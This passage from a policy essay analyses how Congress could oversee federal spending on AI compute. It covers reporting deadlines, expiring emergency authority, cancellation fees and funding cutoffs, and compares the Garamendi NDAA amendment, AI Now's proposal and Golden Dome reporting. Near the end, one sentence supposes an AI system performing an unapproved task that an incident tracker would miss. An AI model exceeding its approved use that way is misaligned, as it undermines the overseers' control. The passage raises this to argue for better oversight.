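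A seven-day deadline should be achievable, since officials normally have three business days to enter a contract in the federal database. Officials should correct wrong figures in a later report and leave the first version on file. The difference between the two versions may be the most useful part of the record, as with Cormann's reasons for the postal survey.

The secrecy objection is stronger here than it is for cash. Someone who knew the chip model and the hours could estimate how large a model an agency was able to train, which would be useful intelligence. That is a reason to put those figures in the annex, but a weaker reason to withhold a yearly total in dollars, since the government already publishes a total for intelligence spending and $800 million would be a small part of it. The annex would also give briefed members a written figure to compare with the next year's.

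Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can continue an emergency if Congress does nothing, and 34 senators can keep it going by sustaining a veto. If the law instead ends the authority after 90 days, the president needs both houses to approve an extension.

Suppose an agency signs a one-year, $800 million contract and has used $197 million by day 90. If the contract charges 30% of the remainder for cancelling, refusing to continue costs another $181 million and saves $422 million. That is just over half the contract's value, compared with a quarter in the coastguard example. The rule should cap the cancellation charge, because agencies could otherwise make refusal pointless by agreeing to a high one. Providers would want a higher price in return, but the size of the increase won't be known until an agency asks for bids.

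The objection to expiry is serious, because in the past year Congress let pay lapse for troops and airport screeners even though hardly anyone wanted them to go unpaid. A softer rule would let the agency keep running what it was running on day 90 but forbid any growth until Congress votes. That would protect a system already in use, but a stubborn executive could keep it running indefinitely. A second deadline, perhaps six months later, would limit that.

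The rule also needs a consequence for failing to give notice. Wording like that of the 2023 Homeland Security clause would stop further spending on the compute once a notice was late, and officials who kept spending would violate the Antideficiency Act. GAO could apply this test using two dates. Suppliers would dislike it because an official's mistake could delay their payment.

If members had to drop parts of the rule, recipient details would be the least serious loss, since an auditor can usually get them from the contract. Losing units and change of use would do the most harm, because nobody can reconstruct them later without records.

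### How the real proposals compare

The widest proposal is *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It responds to Trump's July 2025 order on data centres and argues that Congress can oversee all federal investment in such projects, including every kind of support the order suggests. This would cover tax incentives, which the draft rule misses because they cost the Treasury money without any agency signing a purchase. It would also cover a promise to buy computing time from a centre that does not exist yet. But the proposal is a few paragraphs long and sets no units or deadlines. Because it is about building data centres, it would not cover rented compute or software licences.

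John Garamendi, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, drafted the closest thing to a reporting rule. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would have barred the Pentagon from letting a company build or run a data center unless the defense secretary sent Congress a certification at least 90 days beforehand. The certification would have had to describe the military use, name the systems that would use the computing capacity, disclose any commercial use, cover in-kind payment and confirm that the Pentagon was not responsible for overruns. After the center opened, an annual report would have described the military's use of it.

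That annual description would reveal a change of use, though up to a year late. The amendment does not require reporting of hours, chips or the value of the Army's share, and none of its provisions expire. It would probably not cover an agency that rents time in a centre Amazon already runs. Seven of its nine headings cover subjects such as water, noise and backup power, which matter a great deal in El Paso but would not help an appropriator. The secretary would also have to determine that the centre "poses no risk to national defense", which an official could hardly do honestly for any building full of sensitive computers.

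The committee did not adopt it. *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026) reports the committee's rejection of data centre amendments in early June. The only data centre restriction in the committee's bill came from Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, and would ban Chinese-built components from centres on bases, according to Mother Jones. The Army called the ban an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion of private capital. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) quotes a senior Army official objecting that American industry does not yet make some of the parts. That may well be right, but the objection does not apply to a duty to report hours.

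Members instead added language to the House defence spending bill to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases, as Picon reported. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the defence subcommittee, said residents were entitled to expect Congress to assess the strain on power and water before construction began, according to *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* in the Polish business outlet XYZ. So the scrutiny he described concerns a building's effect on its neighbours and takes place before construction, when members can still intervene, but it would not cover how the chips were used afterwards. The committee also voted down a Democratic amendment to start an investigation into a $620 million Pentagon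 loan to a rare earths company, and its Republican members rejected Rashida Tlaib's proposal to ban AI data centres on federal land.

XYZ notes that most of the proposals ask for analysis and reports and would not block construction. The administration and some Republicans reply that the Pentagon already considers the effects, and that extra procedures would slow the country in its competition with China. The concern about delay has some force against a 90-day wait, particularly when chip prices can double in six weeks, but little against a notice that officials send a week after signing.

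The House defence policy bill would also create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from procurement to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The programme would record failures, so a system that performed an unapproved task without failing might never appear in it. But it would need a list of the department's AI systems, which would also be a good start for reporting what each system is used for and when that use changes.

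The most useful model for the financial side is the appropriators' request for information on Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence programme. While working on the 2026 defence bill, they found that they could not assess its spending because of "insufficient budgetary information". According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*, they asked for a plan within 60 days listing obligations and spending by programme, quarterly updates, and, from the 2028 budget, a separate volume for Golden Dome alone. The draft rule borrows the 60-day deadline. But in June 2026 Democrats were still complaining that the administration had given them no detailed plan. Congress had asked for the plan while continuing to provide the money, so the draft rule cuts off funding when a notice is late.

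According to Mother Jones, the Pentagon asked in May 2026 for another $30 billion to build hyperscale data centres. That is more than 37 times the spy agencies' $800 million. Congress could still attach a rule to that money, because members could amend the Senate Appropriations Committee's 15 November draft of the 2027 defence spending bill.
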